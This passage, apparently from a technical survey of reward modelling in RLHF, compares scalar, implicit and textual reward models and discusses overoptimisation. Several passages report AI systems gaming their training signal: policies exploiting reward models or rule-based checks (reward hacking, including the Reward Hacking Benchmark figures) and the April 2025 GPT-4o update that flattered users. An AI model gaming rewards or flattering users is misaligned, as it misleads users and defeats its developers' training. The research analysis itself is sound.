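Wang and colleagues also report that larger reward models are more resilient to unfamiliar responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. The smallest, also with 7 billion parameters, pushed the policy towards longer answers, while the largest, with 72 billion, kept answer lengths much more stable. Training with the largest also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25. RewardBench scores gave little indication of this difference, at 92.0 for the smallest reward model and 95.2 for the largest.

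This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models reduce overoptimisation. But the comparison is based on the resulting policies, so it does not show whether the improvement came from resilience to unfamiliar text or from better judgement of text in general.

With the small reward model, training was prone to early collapse, and the researchers prolonged it with a KL penalty and two other techniques:

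- Averaging the loss within each response first, and only then across responses, stopped long responses from dominating the update.
- Reward shaping normalised the scores in each group and passed them through the tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1 and so limits the effect of extreme scores.

The table shows each run's best checkpoint before any collapse. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a language model judges the answers, and its style-controlled version is meant to separate substance from style.

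| Reward model | Techniques | Training steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | KL penalty, averaging by response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

The two reward models trained different policies, so only rows with the same reward model are comparable. With the 7B reward model, reward shaping allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 points and the AIME25 score by 2. The longer run seems to have improved the style of the answers more than their substance, although differences this small could be partly chance. All the runs with the 7B reward model used a KL penalty, so the table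 doesn't show the penalty's effect.

With the 72B reward model, training went slightly better without any of the techniques. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend them only when a run shows signs of instability, and their final recipe has no KL penalty. That recipe depends on the reward model staying accurate as the policy changes.

### Automatic checks in place of reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed learned reward models from reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rule-based rewards that check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek's engineers say they chose these rewards because they had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, which they call reward hacking, and because retraining the reward models, as Meta did to keep its own up to date, would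 have taken a lot of computing power.

DeepSeek still needed reward models for requests with no checkable answer. Its helpfulness model has a scalar head and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, labeled the pairs by judging each one four times with the responses in random order. The engineers kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths across the data set. They trained a separate safety model to classify individual responses as safe or unsafe.

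The engineers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. In one run they report, the helpfulness reward rose while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

The two curves resemble those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Gao's gold model judged the same kind of response that the proxy scored. Here, the helpfulness model learned only from questions that needed no reasoning, while Codeforces tests programming. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, as DeepSeek's engineers believe, or it may have become more helpful in conversation and lost some programming skill in the process. People's ratings of the conversational answers could have shown which happened.

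The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different precaution. The preference data for DeepSeek-V3's reward model included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, which, according to the report, helped reduce reward hacking on certain tasks.

Reports from 2026 show a similar division between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. The developers of Mellum 2 trained only on prompts whose answers a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", but it doesn't describe encountering that problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still includes RLHF but places it after training in instruction following, tool use and scientific reasoning, whereas the original Nemotron-Cascade put it first. Meta's chat characters, for which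 no program can check whether a reply is good, depend on learned reward models throughout. Three reports from developers that publish their methods can't show how common these choices are across the industry.

Automatic checks do not eliminate reward hacking either. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with tools and found that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in about 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained purely by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, did so in 13.9%. The paper does not claim to isolate the cause, because the two models differ in their whole post-training.

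### Failures that the raters preferred

Some failures would happen even if a reward model predicted its raters perfectly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not that the update had introduced them as an additional reward. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), includes that detail and also covers changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed that all these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping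 sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Changing the weights of two rewards can be enough to make the policy learn flattery, even if both rewards are accurate on unfamiliar text. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings puts it 2 points below. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2 points. If β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 7 in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

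The raters do seem to have liked the update. In a trial before release, a small group of users seemed to prefer it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial was not an independent check, because it counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

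Neither account mentions out-of-distribution scores. The primary reward model may also have misjudged the new, more flattering answers, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it did, so it would be wrong to cite the episode as a case of reward model collapse.

Meta was more cautious with this kind of signal. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only those two predictions, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. Trained annotators' preferences remained the main reward. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and Meta judged new models largely by user engagement, so a reply that keeps people talking without helping them could score well on both measures.

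After RLHF, NVIDIA's models did better on nearly every benchmark but worse on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with qualities that people like, and that these qualities can conflict with strict constraints. A reward model that matched human preferences more closely might not fix this.

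### Why the causes remain uncertain

A developer could test whether unfamiliar text caused a failure by asking the original raters to compare the trained policy's responses with those of an earlier version. If the raters preferred the new responses, the reward model would have predicted their preference correctly, and the failure would come from what they were asked to judge or what they liked. If they rejected responses that the reward model scored highly, the reward model would be wrong. The developer could then check its accuracy on familiar responses of similar difficulty to see whether unfamiliarity caused the errors.

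None of these developers reports the whole test. NVIDIA's account comes closest, because changing the prompts affected whether training was stable. But new prompts can also be harder or lead to longer answers, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for the reward model's accuracy on the prompts that made training unstable. OpenAI had tested its changes separately and found each beneficial, but it had no test for sycophancy, so the results could not show which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

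Companies also choose which failures to describe. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after the public had used it. A developer that catches a similar problem before release has little reason to report it. The number of published cases is therefore almost useless for estimating how often reward models fail in practice.

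## The arguments that a single number is the wrong form of reward

The developers' reports don't establish why reward models fail, and some researchers suspect the form of the reward. A conventional reward model turns a whole response into one number. Critics object that the number leaves out the reasons for a preference, that the layer producing it doesn't use what the language model has already learned, that its scale is too fine, and that no single scale fits people who disagree. These objections often appear together as complaints about "scalar rewards", but they need different remedies. Scoring responses out of three, for example, avoids an overly fine scale but still leaves out the reasons.

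### The number leaves out the reasons

Suppose a labeler rejects a long answer because of one false sentence. The comparison records only that the answer lost, and Bradley-Terry training lowers the score of the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that a reward model trained this way has trouble distinguishing responses that differ in a few tokens, and learns patterns unrelated to people's real preferences. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, imagine two critiques, one of a correct but redundant response and one of a compact but typo-filled response. Both critiques might be converted to a reward of 0.8, although the responses need different corrections.

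Less information is lost than it seems, because training uses many scores. A reward model that penalises typos will score the compact response higher once the typos are gone, and a policy that samples both versions can learn from the difference. The scoring function can therefore contain the reasons even though a single score doesn't. In the earlier example, a head that rewards only quality fitted the comparisons as well as a head that rewards only length. A note that the choices were based on accuracy would have distinguished the two heads. A scalar reward model can learn from this kind of extra information, as it did from ratings of separate attributes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

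Reinforcement learning also needs a number in the end, because each update has to make tokens more or less probable by some amount. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, criticise scalar rewards for not showing where an error lies. Their reward model writes a critique and lists the good and poor passages, and every token then gets a reward of 1, −1 or 0. The policy never trains on the words of the critique, so the method replaces one number per response with many. They calculate that feedback on a token 20 places before the end counts about 2.8 times as much as it would in a single final reward, but only because they discount rewards by 5% per token. Without discounting, their formulas give the same result for both kinds of reward. The token labels can also be wrong. On UltraFeedback, the reward model found only 22% of the tokens labelled as poor, and fewer than half of the tokens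 it marked as poor carried that label.

Luo and colleagues use written feedback instead of computing a reward. They collect responses with feedback and train a policy to produce each response when given the prompt and the feedback. They then put praise in front of a new prompt so that the policy writes the kind of response that would earn it. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat training on scalar rewards.

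But they also prove that the ideal version of this policy maximises an ordinary scalar reward, the logarithm of the probability of praise, with a KL penalty at β = 1. Suppose the reference policy writes a good answer 10% of the time, and good answers earn praise with probability 0.9 and other answers with probability 0.1. Conditioning on praise then gives a policy that writes good answers half the time, and so does maximising the scalar reward with that penalty. Verbal feedback may make this policy easier to learn, but the goal is the same as with the scalar reward. Coverage also remains a problem, because if the reference policy seldom writes excellent answers, unqualified praise is rare in the data and the trained policy has to extrapolate from mixed comments.

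### The scalar head starts without the output layer's knowledge

The scalar head starts with random weights and replaces an unembedding that pretraining fitted to a vast amount of text. A language model's activations may already contain a direction that represents whether an answer is correct and that the unembedding can turn into "yes" or "no". The new head has to learn that direction from the comparisons alone, and it may instead learn another that fits them equally well.

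The two designs are closer than they seem. Suppose a language model reads a prompt, a response and the question of whether the response is good. If u_yes and u_no are the unembedding's weights for the two words, then, leaving out any constant,

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = (u_yes − u_no) · h

A one-word yes-or-no verdict is also a number that a linear layer computes from the hidden state, and that layer is equivalent to a scalar head with w = u_yes − u_no. It differs from an ordinary scalar head in that its weights come from pretraining and the question prepares the hidden state for the verdict. An engineer could copy u_yes − u_no into an ordinary scalar head and train it on comparisons as usual. A judge that writes out its reasoning first also runs the network many more times before it reaches a verdict.

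Using the output layer doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Implicit reward models compute their rewards from it, yet they failed the paraphrase test that Razin and colleagues' scalar heads passed. A yes-or-no verdict uses the layer differently, so the test doesn't show how well such verdicts generalise. Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss improved reward models that kept a scalar head, which suggests that much of the useful knowledge is in the hidden states.

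A conjecture in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is sometimes read as support for textual rewards. The paper discusses reward models for agents in general, including agents that play video games, and suggests that a reward model might generalise better if its internal representation used natural language. If the training data were "reasonably dense in the space of natural language paragraphs", out-of-distribution inputs might become very rare.

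This is plausible for an agent that sees images, since a new scene may fit an old description. In RLHF the inputs are already text, and comparisons cover far too little of it to be dense. Pretraining data come closer to dense coverage, so the conjecture gives some reason to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. But the conjecture is about the model's internal representation, which a scalar head could also use. Leike and colleagues also expected that a reward model's representations would match short phrases only with special training.

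The same paper warns that a numerical reward can go towards plus or minus infinity far from the training data, because networks built from piecewise-linear functions extrapolate linearly there. The probability of a "yes" stays between 0 and 1, but passing a numerical score through a sigmoid keeps it in the same range. This is a reason to bound the reward, whether it comes from a scalar head or a yes-or-no verdict.

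### A continuous scale separates equally good answers

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One of Skywork's models gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won no title there that year, got −18.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers means that people would choose Djokovic about 66 million times for every time they chose Farah.

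The paper assumes that the responses to a prompt fall into a finite number of classes, and that all responses in a class are equally good. It then defines two measures, where ε is a tolerance below which a gap counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that, when one response is better than another, it scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

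Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Most benchmarks ignore it, because they assume that one response in every comparison is better.

A theorem shows that a reward model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose bad answers have scores spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and good answers between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer outscores every bad one, so discriminative ability is 100% when the tolerance ε is 0. But two good answers almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity is zero. For ε between 0 and 1, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Replacing every score below 0.5 with 0 and every score above it with 1 raises both measures to 100%.

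This requires knowing where the threshold belongs. A threshold in the middle of the good answers' range would separate equally good answers half the time, and by a full point. With real errors, the scores of good and bad answers also overlap. By the paper's formulas for normally distributed errors, if the gap between good and bad is twice the errors' standard deviation, the original scores rank 92% of good-bad pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. A threshold halfway between the classes ranks 71% correctly, ties 27%, and ranks 2.5% wrongly. That may be a good trade for policy training, since a tie doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

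The argument depends heavily on the assumption that responses fall into distinct classes of quality. If quality varies continuously, no two responses are exactly equal, and rounding the reward discards real information.

### Clustering scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows the classes, so Viswanathan and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty to estimate them for each batch of responses. They score every response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units (dropout), and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. For each pair of responses, they treat their scores as independent normal variables and compute the probability that the scores differ by less than a margin Δ. They form clusters in which this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair. Each response's reward is the rank of its cluster. They tuned Δ and p* on 13 handwritten prompts,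 choosing Δ = 10 points and p* = 0.8 for the Skywork models.

Seven of the Wimbledon answers had scores of −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4, −18.8, −19.3 and −21.9. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the method puts the top three in one cluster and the other four in another. The top three are all correct and now tie. The lower cluster contains two correct answers and two wrong ones. Clustering removes the false differences within each cluster, but it can't fix scores that fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

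The method also handles uncertainty oddly on unfamiliar text. The larger the standard deviations, the less likely two scores are to lie within Δ of each other, so greater uncertainty can split a cluster but never merge two. With the Skywork settings, two responses with identical scores would be put in different clusters if each had a standard deviation above about 5.5 points, whereas a cautious method would treat them as tied. The standard deviations may rarely get that large with so little dropout.

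The researchers tested four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 that contains prompts with several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set ε to 0.10:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
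| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for every model. But the benchmark's own overall score fell for all four, partly because it depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Skywork V1 met that condition on 99.0% of prompts with raw scores and on 74.5% after clustering. An appendix also gives a specificity of only 43.6% for clustered Skywork V1 with the same number of dropout samples, barely above the raw figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

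Razin and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used ArmoRM as their gold standard. Its raw result means that some of the "gold" preferences in their data may have been between equally good answers.

### Training policies on clustered rewards

To test the effect on policies, Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data with a deliberate flaw. In most pairs, one response followed the instruction and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both were equally correct, and the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When 20% of the pairs favored hedging, training on the raw scores first improved the policy's instruction following and then damaged it, as the policy filled its answers with hedges. Clustered rewards reduced the hedging and preserved correctness. Clipping extreme scores worked when 10% of the pairs favored hedging but failed badly at 20%.

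In this experiment, the reward model had correctly learned the preferences in its labels. Clustering suppressed the preference for hedging because that preference was weak, and would presumably also suppress a weak preference that people really held.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against the four reward models, using two KL penalty weights and three runs of each kind. Three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the paper counts the other 14 as showing no significant difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's accuracy before this training was 47.2%. Afterwards it was:

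| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The largest gains came from limiting the damage done by raw rewards. With ArmoRM, raw rewards ruined the policy's performance on mathematics, and clustered rewards still left it below its starting point. The drop from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 was not significant because one run broke down and raised the standard deviation to 28 points. With three runs of each kind, the absence of significant losses is weak evidence that clustering is safe.

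Part of the benefit may be specific to GRPO, which amplifies small reward differences within a group even when they are only noise. Clustering prevents this when all eight responses to a prompt fall in one cluster, because their advantages are then zero. The results also qualify Razin and colleagues' finding that higher reward variance speeds up training, since only variance between responses of different quality should help.

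A clustered reward is still one number per response, so the paper's evidence counts against finely graded scores rather than against using a single number. A textual judge that scores answers out of 100 could have the same fault.

### Preferences that no single ordering can represent

Scores put all the responses to a prompt in one order. If most people prefer B to A, most prefer A to C, and most prefer C to B, no set of scores can agree with all three majorities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three equal groups of people. One group always prefers B to A, a second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. A randomly chosen person then prefers B to A with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the same holds for A over C and C over B.

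The response that the Bradley-Terry model scores highest depends on how often labelers compare each pair. If they compare every pair equally often, the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, B scores 0.56 points above A, and C is halfway between them. If 80% are between A and C instead, A scores highest.

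Divided preferences can cause problems even when they contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. A score difference of 0.41 predicts this split, but RLHF treats the difference as a gain in quality. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the ideal policy writes the short one 98% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody openly chose. It adds that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because making the reward implicit doesn't decide whose preferences count.

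Defenders can reply that the formula is just a tractable way to learn from comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes this view, and says the formula doesn't claim that human values are literally scalar. For reward model collapse, a more important reply is that a cycle in preferences makes the scores wrong on familiar text too, so it can't by itself explain why accuracy falls on new text. Policies also overoptimised in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels contained no cycles. Cycles can still make the problem worse as the policy's mix of responses changes.

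### Learning from win rates

Two alternatives drop the assumption that every response has a fixed score and use the probability that one response beats another. One is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains the policy to beat a fixed opponent as often as possible, with a KL penalty. A response's reward is in effect its win rate against that opponent, which can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can grow without limit if a response wins every comparison. If the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, IPO's ideal policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e², about 7.4.

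IPO still assigns one number to each response once the opponent is fixed. In the symmetric cycle, A, B and C each win half the time against an opponent that produces them equally often, so IPO keeps the policy at the reference policy.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues let the opponent change too. They train a preference model that takes two responses together as input, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy writes each of A, B and C a third of the time. A policy that always wrote B would lose two times in three to one that always wrote C.

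The paper argues that such a mixture respects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks by one percentage point and the other groups share the difference, maximising the Bradley-Terry reward gives a policy that always writes A, whereas if that group grows slightly, the policy always writes B. The Nash mixture barely changes in either case. But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would write A only about 22% more often than B, because the scores differ by at most 0.02 points. A random mixture also doesn't give each group the answer it prefers.

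The training algorithm, Nash-MD, compares a response from the policy with one from an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's response wins, and the reward is this probability minus one half, with a KL penalty. Each update still uses a single number, but that number depends on the opponent's response. If the policy has a separate probability for each response, it provably approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

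On a summarisation task judged by PaLM 2, one version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, while a version trained only against the starting policy did so 14.8% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* doesn't present these results as proof that its approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

Its argument about unfamiliar text is that a perfectly trained preference model would not need to change when the policy does, because the true probability that people prefer one response to another doesn't depend on which other responses are in the data. The paper acknowledges that a model trained on limited data still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those it has seen. Reading two responses together frees the model from having to rank all responses consistently but doesn't fill gaps in the training data.

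### What should happen if only the form changes

The four objections make different predictions for an experiment that keeps the pretrained network, the comparisons and the amount of computation the same:

| Suspected fault | Single change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out reasons | Train the model to write a correction or critique instead of a score | Better ranking of unfamiliar responses, mainly where quality and style went together in the training pairs |
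| The head starts with random weights | Start the head from u_yes − u_no | Better ranking of unfamiliar responses, mainly when comparisons are few |
| The scale is too fine | Cluster the finished scores | Less drift in style during policy training, but no new ability to tell good answers from bad |
| One ordering can't fit everyone | Read two responses together | Better predictions where preferences form cycles, on familiar text as well, and no gain when one gold score supplies the labels |

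If a textual reward model also learns from newly written critiques, the scalar model it is compared with should get the same information, for instance through an extra text-generation loss. Otherwise the experiment would test the added data as well as the form of the reward. A judge that reads two responses, reasons at length and then names a winner differs from a scalar model in its output layer, scale, input and amount of computation, so its success would not show which difference helped.

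## Comparisons of numerical and textual reward models

Published experiments vary in how close they come to changing only the form of the reward. Most also change the loss, the input or the amount of computation.

### One network with three ways of scoring

The closest match comes from Razin and colleagues, who compared a scalar head with two alternatives that use the language model's own output layer.

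One alternative is the implicit reward model. Solving the formula for the ideal policy for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this reward to comparisons, which trains the policy without a separate reward model.

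The other alternative is a simple textual judge. It reads a prompt, a response and a question asking whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", without writing any reasoning.

The researchers trained all three kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment they used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and in the other 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from a data set called RewardMATH. They tested the reward models on held-out pairs, on text that was similar in content but worded differently, and on new subjects:

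| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward | Yes/no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
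| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

The yes/no judge keeps the pretrained output layer. If replacing that layer with a randomly initialized scalar head discards useful knowledge, the judge should do clearly better than the scalar head on unfamiliar text. After training on UltraFeedback, it did no better. After training on mathematics, it scored 5.8 points higher than the scalar head on chat and code but 7 points lower on the mathematics from RewardBench. Its score on chat and code was still not far above guessing.

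The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the losses differ: the scalar head learned from the difference between two scores, while the judge learned to answer "Yes" to each chosen response and "No" to each rejected one. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that changing the output layer alone makes a reward model more reliable.

Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of the two responses to each prompt, as a fraction of the standard deviation of all scores in the test set. This measures crowding directly. After training on mathematics, the average gap on chat and code was 0.76 for the scalar head and 0.25 for the yes/no judge. The judge's gap may be smaller partly because its score is a probability. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost equal, although their log-odds differ by 4.6. Using the log-odds as the score would spread out such scores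 without changing their ranking.

After training on UltraFeedback, implicit reward models did worse than scalar heads on new wording but better on new subjects. The advantage on new subjects came from two of the three test sets. Implicit reward models were right on 73.7% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, compared with 51.3% for scalar heads, and on 83.0% of its code pairs, compared with 75.4%. The two kinds did equally well on RewardMATH. The researchers did not determine the reason for these results.

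In the earlier paper on the limited generalisation of implicit reward models, these models were on average 3 points less accurate than scalar heads across five unfamiliar settings, and 7 points less accurate in the worst one. This average depends on how many of the settings change the wording and how many change the subject.

### Why implicit rewards fail on new wording

In the earlier test of agreement and disagreement, the models were trained on responses such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no", then tested on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Yes/no judges and scalar heads ranked the paraphrases perfectly, but implicit reward models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed their preference on the paraphrases.

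The explanation lies in how tokens compete for probability. With fixed hidden states, an update to an implicit reward model adds up the effects of every token in the training response on every token in the new one, whereas a scalar head uses only the hidden states of whole responses. For a token v in a chosen response and a token u in the new response, the effect is proportional to the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by

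ρ = [1 if u = v, otherwise 0] − P(u in v's context) − P(v in u's context) + overlap

The overlap is found by multiplying the two contexts' probabilities for each word in the vocabulary and adding up the products.

Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.4 and a third word 0.2. The overlap is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If the chosen response contains "yes", then ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56 for another "yes", but −0.44 for "certainly". Training on "yes" therefore makes "certainly" less likely, because the two words are alternatives for the same position. The probability of a synonym that fits the context well tends to fall the most. The signs are reversed for rejected responses, so making "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely.

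Razin and colleagues prove that this failure occurs in a simplified setting. Their theorem assumes that the hidden states are fixed, that every training response is a single token, that both kinds of reward model can fit all the training pairs, and that gradient descent takes small enough steps. For two one-token answers a and b to the same prompt, the normalising total in the probabilities cancels, so the difference in implicit reward is β times the change in (u_a − u_b) · h since the start of training, where u_a and u_b are the output layer's weights for the two tokens and h is the prompt's hidden state. Each training pair changes only the weights of its own two tokens. If neither a nor b appears in the training data, their weights don't change and their implicit rewards stay equal.

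The implicit reward model's accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, counting ties as half, no matter how well the hidden states represent meaning. The scalar head can still rank these pairs correctly, because it eventually matches the max-margin direction on every pair that direction ranks correctly.

The theorem predicts ties, but the experiment produced reversals. The cancellation no longer held because the experiment used responses several tokens long and the researchers trained the whole network. The theorem shows only that good hidden states aren't enough to prevent a failure, while the rule for ρ shows how a reversal can happen.

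Some researchers had suggested a different explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 examples, implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for scalar heads, but they produced no valid routes when asked to write one. They can therefore learn to check answers without learning to generate them.

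Overoptimisation can also happen with an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained with DPO and similar methods get worse as they move far from the reference policy, and that this decline often begins before the end of the first pass through the data. These methods have no scalar head, but they still learn from comparisons through a numerical reward.

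### Verdicts with and without reasoning

A judge that only answers yes or no uses almost none of a language model's ability to work with text. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested judges that reason in writing before choosing between two responses. All the reward models in the study started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

The reasoning judge first wrote reasoning and a verdict for each pair in the preference data. It was then trained with DPO to make reasoning that led to the labelled verdict more probable than reasoning that led to the opposite one. Because the judge learned from its own explanations, nobody had to write new ones. A second textual judge learned to name the preferred response in one token, without reasoning first.

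Trained on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the reward models gave these results:

| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no reasoning | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry | about 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| Trained judge, no reasoning | about 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained judge, with reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% |

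(The paper elsewhere gives 77.8% for the untrained reasoning judge on RewardBench, and it shows the scalar model's exact score there only in a chart.)

The trained models performed equally well on familiar data. On RewardBench, the one-token judge, which gives no reasoning, did better than the scalar model. But the two differed in more than the form of their output, since the judge also read both responses together and learned from a different loss. Reading the responses together is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judge also did better than PairRM, another reward model that compares two responses.

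Reasoning added another 3 points on RewardBench. Most of this gain seems to come from the safety category, where the reasoning judge reached 91.0% and the best model without reasoning reached 81.8%. In the benchmark's other three categories, the two trained judges performed about equally well.

The reasoning judges also used more computation, because their scores are majority votes over 32 separate pieces of reasoning. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. If that figure applies to the 81.9% result, a single verdict would have been right about 78.1% of the time, slightly less often than the judge that wrote no reasoning. Majority voting wouldn't help a scalar head, which gives the same score every time, but an engineer could spend similar computation on an ensemble of scalar models, a comparison the study doesn't include.

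The advantage of reasoning was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a data set about mathematics, code and logic. The reward models that wrote no reasoning reached about 94% on held-out pairs, and the reasoning judge reached 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning judge did best with 87.2%, while the judge without reasoning scored 70.8% and the scalar model did worse than guessing. Voting added about 5 points on RewardBench in this experiment, so a large gap would remain without it.

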